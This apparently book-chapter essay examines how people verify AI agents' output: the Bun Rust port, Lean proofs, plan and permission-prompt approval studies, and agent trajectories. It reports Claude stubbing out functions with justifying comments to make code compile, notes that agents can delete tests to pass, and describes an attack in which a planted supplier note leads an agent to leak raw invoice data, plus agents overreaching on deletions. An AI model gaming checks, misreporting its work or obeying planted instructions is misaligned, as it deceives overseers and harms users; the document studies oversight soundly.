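In May 2026 Jarred Sumner merged a change of about a million lines that no person had read in full. Sumner created Bun, a program developers use to run and package JavaScript, and originally wrote it in the language Zig. The change rewrote it in Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept crashing Bun. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how copies of Anthropic's Claude model, up to about 64 at a time, translated the program in 11 days.

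Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so the account comes from an interested party. There is some outside evidence that the new version works well enough to use. The programmer Willison (2026) searched the files of an installed copy of Claude Code and found the version number of a Bun release that was not yet public.

The Zig program had 535,496 lines, excluding comments. Suppose a reviewer reads 300 lines an hour, somewhat slower than the 460 or so implied by the time limit in the eye-tracking study of code review. One reading would take

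535,496 ÷ 300 ≈ 1,785 hours,

or about 45 working weeks. The change that Sumner merged was longer, with 1,009,272 added lines, and would take about 84 weeks. At its fastest, Claude wrote some 1,300 lines a minute, and each such minute produced more than four hours of reading. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year to do the translation by hand, so reading the result once would have used up more than half of the labour saved.

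### The old program as specification

A translated program should do what the original did, which gives it a specification that most new software lacks. Sumner asked for a mechanical, file-by-file port that changed Bun's behaviour as little as possible, so nobody had to decide what Bun should do.

The old program also came with tests. The team had written them in TypeScript instead of Zig, so they ran unchanged on the Rust version. The Linux suite contains 60,624 tests, which make almost 1.4 million comparisons between actual and expected results. The tests predated the agents' code and did not reflect the agents' misunderstandings, unlike tests that an agent writes for its own work.

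An agent told to make every test pass can do so by deleting the difficult ones. Sumner reports that no test was missing or skipped at the end, and personally checked that the tests were running. After the first full run, 972 test files had failures. Two days later, 23 did. Sumner merged the change once the whole suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

### What the engineer looked at instead

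Before translation began, Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and read over the resulting guide. Claude then translated three files as a trial. During the main run, two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code, with instructions to find faults. Sumner mostly monitored the agents' output, checked that the reviewers were catching real discrepancies, and compared "a lot of the code" with the Zig original.

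It is unclear how much that was. Someone who did nothing but read for ten hours a day would get through 33,000 lines in 11 days, about 3 percent of the change. A sample of that size is good for finding recurring faults. For example, when Claude had to make the code compile, it began replacing difficult functions with empty stand-ins and justifying its workarounds in long comments. Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, rather than repairing each one himself, and the pattern stopped within hours. But a fault that occurs on only one line has about a 97 percent chance of falling outside such a sample.

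### Passing every test and still being wrong

A two-line program is enough to show what tests can miss. This one returns the number of days in February:

```
def days_in_february(year):
    return 29 if year % 4 == 0 else 28
```

A function that gives 29 days to February in every year divisible by four would pass all 199 tests if a tester tried every year from 1901 to 2099. It would still be wrong about 2100, which is divisible by four but is not a leap year.

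Bun's port had faults of this kind. By July, users and developers had found 19 things that worked in the Zig version but failed in the Rust version. All 19 have since been fixed, and Sumner explains four of them.

In Zig, an "assert" is an ordinary function that checks a condition, and any code inside its brackets runs. The similar-looking Rust command is left out of the release version, along with any code inside it. One of these checks contained an instruction that the development server needed, so some web pages stopped updating properly while a programmer edited them. The debug version did not have this fault. A second fault made the new program crash on a leftover byte at the end of certain text files, which the old program had ignored. A third put a stray letter after package names in a menu.

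The fourth was a placeholder number that Claude had filled in, with a comment explaining that a later stage would supply the real one. The later stage never did, so the number of long file names Bun could store fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that some real projects exceeded.

A person reading every line would probably have caught the placeholder, because the comment revealed it, but might well have missed the "assert", because the two versions look almost identical. Sumner says that most of the 19 faults were of that type. Reading would have helped, but it would not have found everything that the tests missed. The count includes only faults that somebody had noticed within two months, before the official release.

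The team has since added fuzzing, in which a computer runs a program on many generated inputs and checks for failures. Fuzzing has run Bun's parsers, the parts that interpret code and other structured text, 100 billion times and led to about 15 proposed fixes. It doesn't require a list of expected answers, but without one it mainly finds crashes and would miss a wrong result such as a 29th day in February 2100.

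Rust's compiler provides a narrower but stronger check. It rejects ordinary Rust code that could use a piece of memory after releasing it, which rules out that error for every input. Programmers can exempt passages by marking them "unsafe", and about 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines were marked this way. A reviewer worried about memory errors can start with those lines, which would take about 90 hours to read, compared with 2,600 for the whole program. The guarantee does not cover the C and C++ libraries that Bun also uses, or whether the program does the right thing.

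### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians can get a guarantee that covers every case of almost any claim they can state precisely. Many use Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* starts with about the simplest possible example:

```
theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := rfl
```

The statement comes before `:=` and the proof after it. Here the proof is the single word `rfl`, which means that both sides work out to the same value. Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks proofs, calculates both sides, gets 2 for both and accepts the proof. It would reject the same proof of 1 + 1 = 3.

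Longer proofs combine many steps, and each step may rely only on definitions, axioms and theorems already proved. Suppose Lean has accepted the theorem that every multiple of 4 is even. To use this theorem to show that 2028 is even, somebody must supply a proof that 2028 is a multiple of 4, such as the calculation 4 × 507 = 2028. If they supply a proof of something else, such as that 2028 is greater than 4, the kernel rejects the step.

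The kernel repeats this comparison for every step, and one failure anywhere stops it from accepting the theorem. The number of steps hardly matters with Lean, unlike with a human reviewer, though a long proof needs a powerful computer. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, describes an attempt to check Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The check ran out of memory, and succeeded only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores.

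A file can also compile without proving anything. The placeholder `sorry` makes Lean accept a missing proof, and users can add their own axioms, including false ones. A simple command lists the axioms a theorem depends on, and a finished proof should use no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends more caution for AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed, and groups them with deliberate attempts to deceive. A trusted person should first write the theorem's statement in a separate file. A tool called comparator then confirms that the submitted proof is of exactly that statement, with the same definitions, and can have several independently written kernels check it. The user must still trust Lean's logic and assume that the kernels don't all share a bug. Xena mentions a past bug in Lean that affected its ability to reject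 invalid proofs, but a bug shared by all the kernels is much less likely than a mistake in the human-written statement.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Suppose whoever wrote the February program also writes its specification, which requires the function to return 29 for every year divisible by four and 28 for every other year. Lean could prove that the program meets this specification for every year. The proof would be valid, but the program would still return 29 for February 2100, which has 28 days, because the programmer made the same mistake in the program and the specification.

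Mistakes of this kind can be hard to see. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Xena gives a version in Lean that looks right but refers to "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, that version is false. Anyone trying to prove it would fail and might discover why, but an AI asked to prove or disprove it could produce a valid disproof of this version, labelled Fermat's Last Theorem.

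A statement that claims more than the intended theorem is often false, and then no proof of it will compile. A statement that claims less is easier to prove, and the checker will accept the proof without warning. People therefore need to read the statement and every definition it depends on, even if they read nothing else.

The company Axiom formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry whose original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its AI agents produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. At 300 lines an hour, reading them would take one person 69 years of full-time work. Xena counts around 5,600 lines containing the definitions needed to understand the theorem's statement. Those would take 19 hours at the same speed, though dense mathematics surely takes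 longer.

Even so, the Xena blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional entries in the catalogue, but considers the proof itself the best evidence that the definitions are right. If a wrong definition left a group out, the claim that the catalogue is complete would be false and nobody could prove it. This argument is weaker for a definition so loose that it includes groups that don't belong.

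Sometimes the mismatch is easy to see. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of its results came with Lean code. Xena found that in about 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and in some it proves only intermediate results. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the main theorem in these cases, but a reader could easily assume so because the paper comes with Lean code. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-formalized research, carries a notice that Lean has checked the proofs but people still need to verify whether the statements match the originals.

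### The Yang–Mills committee

Later that October, OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which in its best-known form describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had calculated with the theory for decades, but nobody had proved that a mathematical object with the required properties exists in four dimensions. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described the company's new manuscripts as "raw research data" and said it had asked outside experts to act as shepherds for them. Five physicists, chaired by David Gross, took on the Yang–Mills manuscript. Lausson's *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (2026) reported that they had a 1,147-page written proof as well as the Lean code.

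The committee published its progress in a series of statements. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were comparing the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and checking that the Lean version agreed with the written one.

Douglas and colleagues reported the result on 25 November. They left it to the computer to check that the formal proof was valid. The hard question was whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it announced. At first it had not quite done so, because the theorem it offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to show that the object it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

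A toy example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose someone sets out to prove that there is a prime number above 100, constructs the number 101, and proves only that it is odd and greater than 100. Lean cannot detect the gap, because the weaker theorem is true. The number 105 is also odd and greater than 100, but it is not prime. A reviewer who notices this can ask for a proof that 101 is prime, which would show that the original construction was correct.

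The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. Proof checkers can't detect this, because whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on who thought of the argument. Only someone who knows the field's history can tell whether a paper treats its predecessors fairly. The proof also leaves out the "mass gap", the claim that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero. The Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problem requires both the construction and the mass gap, and the mass gap was still unproven in late November.

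Outsiders could not examine any of this for several weeks because the committee kept the material private while it worked, and mathematicians complained. Douglas and colleagues still think a short, fixed delay is worthwhile, because the proof can then appear with an account of what it does and does not establish. But they concluded that the physics community should set such a policy, and they released the rest of OpenAI's material labelled as unassessed.

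Mathematicians were much faster to check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge produced the proof with Claude's help. *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude* (Linford, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled its 17 million lines and that volunteers certified it within a day. Public access to the code must have helped, but it probably also mattered that a checked formal statement of the hypothesis already existed. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated formula and name it "TheRiemannHypothesis", but notes that Lean's main mathematical library, Mathlib, already contains a version of the real hypothesis that its maintainers have checked. For Yang–Mills, the committee had to work out for itself which tests would be strong enough.

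### Which everyday artifacts have a specification

Few people at work ask an AI to prove a theorem or translate a finished program. How much a computer can check for them depends on whether somebody can write down, in advance and exactly, what a good result would be. These are rough judgments for some common cases:

| Artifact | Possible specification | Left for people to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Translation of an existing program | The old program and its tests | Whether the old behaviour was right |
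| Payroll calculation | Tax rules and worked examples | How an ambiguous rule applies |
| Rules on who may open which file | Combinations that must never occur | Whether the list is complete |
| New feature in an app | Whatever somebody has written down | Whether it is what users need |
| Business plan or research report | Correct sums and real quotations | Almost everything else |

Security rules suit formal proof particularly well because they often require that something never happen. A test suite can try only some of the paths an attacker might type into a function like the one in the Stanford study, but a proof could cover all of them. A reader commenting on *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), a blog post that suggests uses for easily produced formal proofs, lists the consistency of security policies, limits on liability in smart contracts (programs that carry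 out agreements automatically) and critical algorithms. The reader adds that even in these cases people must still work hard to decide what to write down, although easier proofs let them try out a statement, see what follows from it and revise it more often.

Somebody could write a checklist for the business plan and have a computer apply it, but a plan can meet a requirement to "consider three competitors" and still misjudge all three. The more an artifact's value depends on such judgments, the less of the reading an automated check can replace.

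### No such check for a risk score

A hotline's risk score is far shorter than any of these artifacts, but no test or proof can establish whether the worker should accept it. A computer can check the calculation. In Allegheny County, automatically comparing the tool's inputs with the county's records could have exposed the false zeros years earlier. An engineer could also prove that the software applies its formula correctly to any inputs. Both checks would be worth having, but they would cover only the software, so the worker would still have to decide what to do about the family.

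Bun's team knew the expected result of each test before the Rust version existed. The hotline worker can't check the score against a known result, because the event it predicts has not happened yet.

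## Approving before an agent acts: plans and permission prompts

A person can also review an AI agent's work before the agent does it, and many agents offer two chances to do so. At the start, the agent can present a plan that lists its proposed steps, and the person can accept, edit or reject it. Later, the agent can stop before a single action, such as running a command or sending a file, and show a permission prompt where the person allows or refuses that action.

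*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an office task in which approval goes wrong. A user tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and give the outside auditor only the totals. An attacker has planted instructions in a note from one supplier, and they lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. Suppose it had also presented a plan at the start: read the invoices, compare them with the payments, write up the totals, send the report.

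| Point of approval | What the reviewer sees | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Four sensible steps that match the request | The supplier's note, which the agent has not yet opened |
| Permission prompt | A permitted tool, an approved recipient, an ordinary file name | The raw rows inside the file |

The user could read both carefully and still approve the leak. To prevent the leak, the user would have to open the file or find out how the agent made it.

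### Equal trust in sound and faulty plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people review plans. In a simulation that used no real money, 248 people completed six everyday tasks with an agent built on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The tasks included exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, setting an alarm and planning a trip to Japan. Three of the agent's plans were sound and three had faults. Some participants could edit the plans, and the others had to accept them unchanged. Half of each group could correct the agent's actions one at a time, and the rest had to let it run.

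All participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers counted trust as accurate if a person trusted a sound plan or distrusted a faulty one. Depending on the task and the group, trust was accurate in 75 to 97 percent of cases for sound plans but in only 3 to 27 percent for faulty ones, because people trusted most plans of both kinds. Averaged over the three tasks of each kind, participants who could not edit trusted about 87 percent of both the sound and the faulty plans. Approval at equal rates does not help separate sound plans from faulty ones. If half of all plans are faulty before such a review, half of the approved plans are faulty after it.

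Letting people edit the plans did not make their trust more accurate on any task, and on the alarm task it made it less accurate. It also lowered their confidence and increased their mental effort. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan, but their edits helped with only one of the three faulty plans. In that task, the user wanted to make two currency transactions, and the plan put both into one step. The agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always dropped a transaction unless somebody split the step. With editing, the task succeeded in 10 to 13 percent of cases instead of none. Edits made all three sound plans worse on average. When the agent then ran without further help, success on the alarm task fell from 95 to 75 percent.

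The measure of accurate trust is limited because it compares people's trust with experts' grades for the plans, not with the results. The credit card plan counted as faulty, yet the agent got the right result 78 percent of the time without help. The plan for Japan counted as sound, but without help the agent usually chose an unsuitable itinerary and succeeded only 6 percent of the time. The currency plan is the clearest evidence of misplaced trust, since it never worked unedited and at least 80 percent of those who could not edit it trusted it. Even there, the plan was faulty because it broke a formatting rule that participants had just learned in a tutorial, not because the idea behind it was bad.

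The agent also reached a wrong result in 235 of the 717 cases where the plan was sound, mostly because it filled in a wrong detail or did not produce a valid action. Current agents carry out such simple tasks far more reliably, but they too can depart from an approved plan.

### Questions that make reviewers look again

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested whether a compulsory question makes people review a plan more critically. They gave 214 people AI plans for five writing tasks and drafts based on those plans. Three of the plans had a planted fault: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. After a first verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step, a second had to say what would happen if the most important step changed or failed, and a third had to do both. A control group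 only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback, and the researchers checked whether it mentioned the planted faults.

People judged the flawed plans less accurately than the sound ones. Those asked to identify an assumption accepted flawed work least often. The difference was significant compared with those who answered the what-if question but not compared with the control group, so the experiment provides little evidence that asking people to identify an assumption is better than asking nothing. Participants still rated the what-if question as more helpful.

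The paper's results also contradict each other. Its regression, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, ranks the four groups in exactly the reverse order, with the assumptions group least accurate, and also reverses the result for flawed and sound plans. The regression may have counted wrong answers, although the text says it counted right ones. If so, it would favour the assumptions question even over no question, but this can't be confirmed from the text alone.

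### Why a plausible plan passes

A reader can quickly check whether a plan covers the request and puts its steps in a sensible order, and language models are good at writing plans that pass both checks. But whether the steps will work depends on facts outside the plan, such as what the files contain and how the agent will carry out each step. In Fok and Weld's maze example, a person can verify a drawn path by tracing it. Reviewing a plan is more like reading written directions without seeing the maze, because the plan doesn't include the facts needed to check its steps.

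Missing steps are especially hard to notice because the reviewer has to think of them unaided. That means redoing some of the planning that the agent was supposed to handle.

Reviewers have an advantage in judging whether an agent has understood the task, because they know what they meant to ask for. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, 65 percent said they step in because an agent has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, while only 34 percent mentioned a risky or destructive command. A plan can reveal a misunderstanding before the agent has done any work. The two experiments may underestimate this benefit, because participants reviewed plans for tasks assigned by researchers and had no intentions of their own to compare with the plans.

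### What an approval rate of 97 percent can show

Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reject 39 percent of the plans it presents but only 3 percent of its permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic infers from the 97 percent approval rate that many users approve prompts by reflex, which may well be true, but the rate doesn't prove it.

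Let *b* be the share of prompts that deserve refusal, *c* the share of those that users refuse, and *f* the share of harmless prompts that they refuse. Then

share refused = *b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*.

Anthropic's figure fixes only the left side, at 3 percent. Very different invented cases fit it:

| Prompts that deserve refusal (*b*) | Of these, refused (*c*) | Harmless prompts refused (*f*) | All prompts refused |
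|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 0% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 2.9% | 3% |
| 20% | 15% | 0% | 3% |

Users in the first row are perfect reviewers. Those in the second row catch every dangerous action but refuse many harmless ones, perhaps because they have changed their minds about the task. Those in the third row let most dangerous actions through. The higher rejection rate for plans doesn't show that users review plans better than permission prompts, since plans may deserve rejection more often.

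Developers' own accounts are better evidence of habitual approval. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64 percent said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61 percent among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, not significantly lower than among the rest. Careful code review can't make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents approved actions without close review more often than other developers. Quick approval is reasonable for some harmless commands, and the survey did not ask whether any of these approvals had led to harm.

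Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely participants examined a request depended on the risk, their trust in the agent and time pressure. The researchers therefore warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may only reflect fatigue. A tool that stops asking about an action after ten approvals could permanently allow something the user approved only because they were tired.

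Many users avoid some or all of the prompts. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and that about half of active command-line users have written rules that let some commands run without a prompt.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of work without a reply from the user), compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions.

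Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the averages can't show whether the people who approve everything also keep watching. In about a third of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical information or corrections, and 17 percent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the five most common reasons was specifically about a dangerous action. Interrupting is useful against a mistake that unfolds over several minutes, but a deletion may finish before anyone can react.

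The study argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. That argument is strong if people approve out of habit. The argument also suits a company whose product is more useful when it stops for approval less often.

### Planting a dangerous command

To measure how well people review permission prompts, a researcher has to plant actions that deserve refusal and count how many people refuse them. The study must also count refusals of harmless actions, because someone who refuses everything will catch every planted one. To measure calibration, it has to record how sure people are of each decision. The dangerous prompts should be rare and follow many harmless ones, as they do at work. The researcher also needs to know whether each dangerous prompt contained enough information to reveal the danger,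 because if it didn't, the test measures the display rather than the reviewer's attention.

Anthropic did part of this before it made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to approve an action.

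The company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they knew was a coding study. During each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6 percent), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). The testers caught only six that auto mode missed, so blocking every command that either one refused would have stopped 89.6 percent.

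The testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Habit is the obvious explanation, but the later figure may also include more people who click quickly, since they would reach 50 prompts sooner.

This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the approval rate, but the participants were working in a test environment, where a bad command could not damage anything of their own. They might have been more careful on their own computers, but they might also have been less careful if they hadn't known somebody was evaluating them. Anthropic does not report how often they refused harmless prompts or how confident they were.

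Auto mode's error rates were measured on an earlier version. That version wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as consent. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

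Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent for auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users had chosen their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the percentages exclude unflagged sessions. If the safety systems flag harmless auto mode sessions more readily than harmless manual approval sessions, auto mode will look safer than it is.

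Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it sells Claude Code, and it reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25 percent more pull requests. But the gap in the experiment is so large that auto mode very probably catches more than people who click through prompts. The experiment did not test whether auto mode catches more than a careful reviewer, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

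### Giving the prompt a case file

Hossain and colleagues tested how much reviewers' decisions depend on what the prompt shows. They assigned 80 volunteers to four displays, 20 to each. Every volunteer decided whether to approve 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe, including some similar to the invoice example.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
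|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, with the relevant events linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People approved fewer unsafe requests when they had more evidence, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. The researchers measured that match with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated probability of being right and the result, which counts as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A score of zero is perfect, and always answering 50 percent gives 0.25. The score improved from 0.210 with the short description to 0.143 with the linked history.

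Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Organising the same facts better may have helped further, with about 8 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals after adjustment, but the 95 percent range ran from 20 points fewer to 4 points more. When the danger depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the linked history.

These reviewers caught far more than Anthropic's testers, but half of the requests they saw were unsafe, so they had reason to be suspicious. When shown the linked history, they also refused 14 percent of the harmless requests. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a user who behaved this way would refuse about 190 harmless actions for every dangerous one. No one would work like that for long, and a user who became less suspicious would probably catch fewer dangerous actions too.

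Another way to reduce the burden is to let people set rules in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise 18 simulated actions, such as purchases and messages. Seven went beyond the assigned task. One group approved each action, a second relied on automatic review, and a third chose a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money.

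The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the share of excessive actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower than with approving each action and 14.5 points lower than with automatic review. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. People approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under the rules. Some participants may have been happy with an action they had not requested, so these approvals may not all have been mistakes in the way that approving a dangerous command is.

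Yan's figures also imply that people asked to approve each action blocked about six percentage points more of the excessive ones than automatic review did. That difference may be due to chance, but it contrasts sharply with Anthropic's result. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, which described the actions in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were excessive. Anthropic's testers had to notice a single bad command among many routine ones.

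### As small as a score, but more frequent

Like a risk score, a permission prompt can be very short and requires a quick decision that may have serious consequences. But an Allegheny hotline worker also had a case file and about half an hour for each call. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the median time for the barest display was 16 seconds. At that rate, a person could answer about 110 prompts in half an hour.

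Prompts often come without any such file. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in working products show a raw command on a single line. Plans and file edits usually have more informative displays. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a command such as `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. It also describes users who turn prompts off because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds in a session.

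Prompts do have one advantage over risk scores, which is that software can often work out what an action will do before it happens, while nobody can look up whether a child will enter foster care. Anthropic describes an agent that was told to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of a program's code. It selected branches on a shared server by matching their names to a pattern and tried to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A prompt that listed each branch, where it was stored and who had last changed it would let the user check the deletion in seconds. In the invoice example, showing the first few rows of report.csv would probably be enough.

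Displays like these take longer to read, so they are practical only if there are fewer prompts. One way to reduce the number of prompts is to stop asking about actions that the user can easily undo. Auto mode, for example, allows edits inside the project folder without any check, because developers can review and reverse them later. None of these experiments tested whether people catch dangerous actions more often when prompts are both rarer and better documented.

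## Reading the record after an agent has acted

People often give an agent a task and come back when it has finished. By then it is too late to approve a plan or a command, so they have to judge the work from the agent's answer, its trajectory and usually a summary. In the invented trajectory below, a user has asked how much a company's Leeds office spent on electricity in 2025.

| Step | What the agent does | Result |
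|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches the shared folder for electricity bills | 24 bills for 2025, from accounts 07 and 12 |
| 2 | Opens the list of offices | Leeds and Hull, without account numbers |
| 3 | Notes that account 07 is Leeds and selects its bills | 12 bills |
| 4 | Reads the amount on each bill | 11 amounts and one unreadable file |
| 5 | Opens a scan of the unreadable bill | £2,210, supply address in Hull |
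| 6 | Adds up the 12 amounts | £25,680 |
| 7 | Adds them up again as a check | £25,680 |
| 8 | Looks up the 2024 total for account 07 | £24,900 |
| 9 | Calculates the change | 3.1 percent more |
| 10 | Answers the user | "Leeds spent £25,680, up 3.1 percent on 2024. I double-checked the total." |

The answer is plausible but wrong, because account 07 belongs to Hull. The agent guessed at step 3, and nothing in steps 1 and 2 supports the guess. Steps 6 to 9 are correct calculations about the wrong office. The two apparent checks, the second addition and the comparison with 2024, could not expose the error because both use the same account.

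A reviewer who redoes the sum will also get £25,680. To find the flaw, the reviewer has to notice that the address in step 5 conflicts with the guess in step 3, even though the agent opened the scan only to read an amount. A record of ten steps has 45 pairs of steps that could conflict in this way, and a record of 60 steps has 1,770. Nobody compares every pair, but a reviewer has to remember the agent's early assumptions while reading all the later steps.

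### Early errors, late symptoms

Real trajectories follow a similar pattern. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,184 failed runs of coding agents on command-line tasks. An AI model drafted the labels, and two people then read each run and decided the final labels. By step 7, half of the runs contained the error that decided the outcome. By about step 12, half had passed the point after which the agent never recovered. It took until about step 16 for half to show any visible sign of trouble. The agents ran on models from 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, so agents on newer models may fail less often or detect trouble sooner.

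Even specialists need a long time to trace a failure to its source. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts examined 184 failed runs in which several AI agents had worked together to answer a question. They looked in each run for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per run, and each expert was unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their first answers. If an agent had failed to find a fact on a website, for instance, the experts had to visit the site to learn whether the fact was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

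Those experts knew that every run had failed. An ordinary user must first decide whether there is an error to find, and people disagree about that too. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), at least two paid annotators judged each of 106 runs by a web agent. They agreed moderately on whether the agent had succeeded, with a kappa of 0.53 to 0.57, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement was probably about what counts as success, for example whether an agent may book a table through OpenTable when the user asked for Resy.

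After giving their verdicts, the annotators read an AI system's assessment of the same run and changed 16.6 percent of the verdicts, nearly all from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues report that the AI had pointed out failures the annotators had missed, though some annotators may have just deferred to it.

### Small errors in a long display

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's work, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser. Its display shows each planned step, a description of each action, and screenshots taken as it works.

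In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time and could change the plan or take over the browser whenever they liked. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical trouble, these were the results:

| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart | 1 of 9 |
| List all tuna appetizers on a recipe website | 5 of 10 |
| Work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

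The one participant whose pizza order went wrong had added two side dishes. According to the agent's text, the cart held three items. The participant believed this, but the cart in the browser held only two. In the recipe task, the agent usually failed to scroll down to the appetizer section, although the section's heading was visible.

The aquarium task required several small decisions that the user had not thought to specify. In six runs, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of the three arrived at the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two participants noticed. One participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it".

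Participants found the display long and repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final answer and opened the details only if something seemed odd. This catches absurd results efficiently, but it can miss an estimated ticket price, because the resulting total looks as reasonable as a correct one.

### Trusting a reasonable process

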